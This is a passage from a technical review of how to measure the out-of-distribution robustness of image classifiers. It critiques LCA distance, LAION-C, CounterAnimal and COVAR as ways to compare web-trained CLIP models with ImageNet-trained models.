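Adding a label for each model's family to ImageNet accuracy as a predictor could produce much of the same improvement. Shi, Gare and colleagues didn't compare LCA distance with this combination, so it's unclear whether the distance adds anything beyond the label. The 39 models also aren't all independent. The list includes OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model three times, and it contains five pairs of LAION-400M checkpoints from consecutive rounds of training.

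### Do better mistakes mean better features?

The argument for LCA distance is that related classes share features that survive a distribution shift. A model that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will sometimes confuse them with flamingos. A model that relies on grass in the background may confuse ostriches with lions, and it will fail when the grass is missing.

Shi, Gare and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data containing two pairs of related classes. One model used a feature that reflected the pairs, and the other used a feature that separated the four classes better but did not reflect the pairs. The second model had a lower ID error rate (14% compared with 33%) but a higher LCA distance (2.0 compared with 1.0). When its feature was missing from the OOD data, its error rate rose to 75%, the same as random guessing, while the first model's stayed near 32%.

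This shows that the idea can work, but the simulation assumes its conclusion by removing only the feature that was unrelated to the pairs. Removing the other feature would have made the model with the lower LCA distance fail. Real backgrounds are also sometimes related to the tree. Many water birds are related, so a model that relies on water could make mistakes that look sensible.

Training experiments give somewhat better evidence. Shi, Gare and colleagues trained new final layers for six networks, using a loss that also rewarded giving higher probability to classes close to the right answer. They then averaged these layers with ordinary ones. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, while ImageNet-R accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.9 points for five networks and by 6.0 points for the sixth. Using the class tree seems to help with renditions, but these gains are much smaller than the 20-point lead of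 a ResNet-50 CLIP model over an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R.

### Other reasons for CLIP's low distances

One possible reason is that the score averages only over mistakes, so correct answers don't count. The ordinary ResNet-50 got 73.3% on ImageNet with an LCA distance of 6.54, and the CLIP model got 57.9% with a distance of 6.33. That is 26.7 mistakes per 100 images for ResNet-50 and 42.1 for CLIP. Suppose CLIP made all of ResNet-50's mistakes plus another 15.4, and the extra ones had an average distance of 5.96. CLIP's average would then be 6.33, a better score than ResNet-50's, even though it avoided none of ResNet-50's mistakes.

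This could easily happen with models trained on different data. An ImageNet model has learned from labelled examples of each dog breed, while a web-trained model may know that an animal is a terrier but not which kind. The web-trained model's extra mistakes would be mild and lower its average LCA distance. In that case, LCA distance partly measures whether a model has trained on ImageNet's labels, which is the same difference that biases the single-ID measure.

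Zero-shot classification could also lower the distance, because related classes often have similar names, such as "Irish terrier" and "Norfolk terrier". WordNet is a database of words, so a classifier built from text may match WordNet's tree for reasons unrelated to visual robustness.

As a partial check, Shi, Gare and colleagues built 75 other trees by clustering the image features of their models. With these trees, the average correlation between LCA distance and OOD accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.77 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 0.88 to 0.71 on ImageNet-R. The result doesn't depend entirely on WordNet, but CLIP's mistakes still came from a classifier built from text.

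The CLIP models trained only on LAION's photographs would provide a stronger test. If their LCA distances are similar to those of ordinary LAION models, which do much better on renditions, LCA distance can't explain why CLIP does well on drawings.

### Test sets built around ImageNet's weaknesses

Changing the OOD test addresses a different problem. A test set can be difficult for one kind of model but resemble another's training data. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its images were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the *LCA-on-the-Line* results, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1.8% of these images correctly, while the ResNet-50 CLIP model classified 21.8% correctly, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP model was trained on different data, so it would not be expected to make the same mistakes.

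ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's photographs, has a similar problem. *LAION-C* shows that images with these effects are easy to find in LAION by searching for the effects by name.

### LAION-C

The LAION-C test set applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet test photographs:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of similar colour.
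- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternating squares.

Each distortion has five strength levels. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people can take it too. It has 131,040 images.

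*LAION-C* checks that its images are unfamiliar by comparing image features using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is larger when two collections look less alike. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is also harder for models, but this is weaker evidence because a familiar image can still be difficult. The distortions don't remove all the useful information, since training a large model on distorted images raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

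The results include models with very different training data:

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | ImageNet | 82.3% | 33.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k and ImageNet | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k and ImageNet | 88.6% | 57.3% |

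The largest LAION model in the table has the highest LAION-C accuracy. But at an ImageNet accuracy of about 85.5%, the model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection beats the LAION model by nearly 11 points. This isn't a fair test of the data either, because the LAION model divides images into coarser patches. Even the two models trained only on ImageNet differ by 13 points, so factors other than the training source also affect accuracy.

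An unfamiliar test still needs a baseline, because general accuracy affects the score. The distorted photographs come from ImageNet, which may favour models trained on similar ones. Models may also score well without recognising the object itself. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and *LAION-C* suggests that some models succeed by using the visible background.

### CounterAnimal

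CounterAnimal uses ordinary photographs instead of artificial distortions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* to find backgrounds that mislead CLIP. They collected animal photos from the nature site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. For each animal, the "easy" group contains photos with the background on which the model was most accurate, and the "hard" group contains photos with the background on which it was least accurate. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds.

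The test set has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet models generally lost less accuracy between the two groups than CLIP models did. They also report that this holds when they measure effective robustness. Some of their results allow a rough check, by pairing CLIP models with ImageNet models that have similar accuracy on the easy photos:

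| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

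The CLIP models do worse on the hard photos in four of the five pairs, by about 2 to 5 points, and OpenAI's model does slightly better in the fifth. Web-trained models don't show their usual advantage here, but this is only modest evidence that they are less robust.

Using a CLIP model to sort the photos also puts CLIP models at a disadvantage, much as ImageNet-A's selection does to ImageNet models. The CLIP model that sorted the photos lost 30.2 points between the groups, while two larger networks trained on the same data lost 20.9 and 17.6. A fair comparison of the two kinds of model would also need a test set sorted by an ImageNet model's failures. *From What to How* (2025) used other images and reached the opposite conclusion, that CLIP is less sensitive to misleading features than linear classifiers. Its test included 50 misleading features already known from a particular dataset.

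### How much of the gap comes from backgrounds?

The hard photos could also differ from the easy ones in other ways. For example, a flamingo in the sky has a different pose from one standing in water.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting out the animal and replacing the background with grey. For a ViT-L/14 CLIP model, the gap between the groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained. The gap for AlphaCLIP, which takes a mask of the object as an extra input but still receives the background, fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2.

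The grey-background result is more useful because that test removes the background completely. But Rubinstein and colleagues also cropped each image around the animal and enlarged it, which would reduce any difference between the groups in how large the animals appear. Backgrounds may therefore account for less than the 6.5 points that disappeared.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked at individual mistakes instead. They divided each image into regions, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time, and measured how much the image's match with the predicted class weakened. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the most important regions lay mainly in the background.

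A ViT-B/16 CLIP model got 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the background drove only 6.23% and 7.26% of those mistakes. Background-driven mistakes would affect 2.0% of the easy photos and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

This method probably misses some effects of the background. If CLIP's top two predictions are similar cats, the background could determine which one ranks first, even though the animal matters more overall. Greying out the background would reveal that effect. Both studies still suggest that the accuracy gap overstates CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

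Recent papers still use the test set. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the accuracy drop as evidence that CLIP relies partly on context. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains classifiers on animals that each appear against only one background, then tests them with the backgrounds swapped. This makes the background a more useful shortcut during training, but the photos can still differ in pose and size.

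### Changing one thing at a time

Agarwal and colleagues created COVAR, a set of edited images, to separate these causes. They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 kinds of background. They then changed properties such as size, viewpoint and rotation to produce 396,000 images. In the supplement to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), human raters gave the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object.

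Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 CLIP model by an average of 23.8 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Background-driven mistakes made up 15.6% of all mistakes, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal, so CLIP does rely on backgrounds to some extent. It relied on them more when the objects were smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP variants but no models trained only on ImageNet. Among four ViT-L/14 models with the same image resolution but different web data, the share of background-driven mistakes on the background-edited images ranged from 15.7% to 17.1%, so the choice of web source made little difference there. The experiment doesn't show whether ImageNet models would do better.

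### How the approaches compare with the multi-ID measure

| Approach | Must the training data be known? | Models to train | Main remaining bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-ID measure | Yes, to build matching test sets | About 100 for two sources | Can subtract a real benefit of broader data | A ranking, and how much of a lead ID accuracy predicts |
| LCA distance | No | None | Can reward a model for making extra mild mistakes | A ranking |
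| LAION-C | Partly, to check that the distortions are unfamiliar | None | Uses ImageNet photos and doesn't adjust for general accuracy | A ranking |
| CounterAnimal | No | None | Uses photos selected by CLIP's failures | An accuracy gap with several possible causes |
| COVAR | No | None | Depends on image editing and on how mistakes are classified | A partial explanation of CLIP's mistakes |

The multi-ID measure can't properly cover OpenAI's CLIP models. For these models, I would use LAION-C before LCA distance, because LCA distance still depends on how a model behaves on ImageNet. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the training data contained distortions like LAION-C's, but such distortions are much less likely to be common on the web than sketches or blurred photos.

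When the training data is public, LAION-C could also serve as the OOD test set in a multi-ID comparison, which would avoid the problem of drawings in LAION. But the result would apply only to artificial distortions, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts often doesn't carry over to natural ones.
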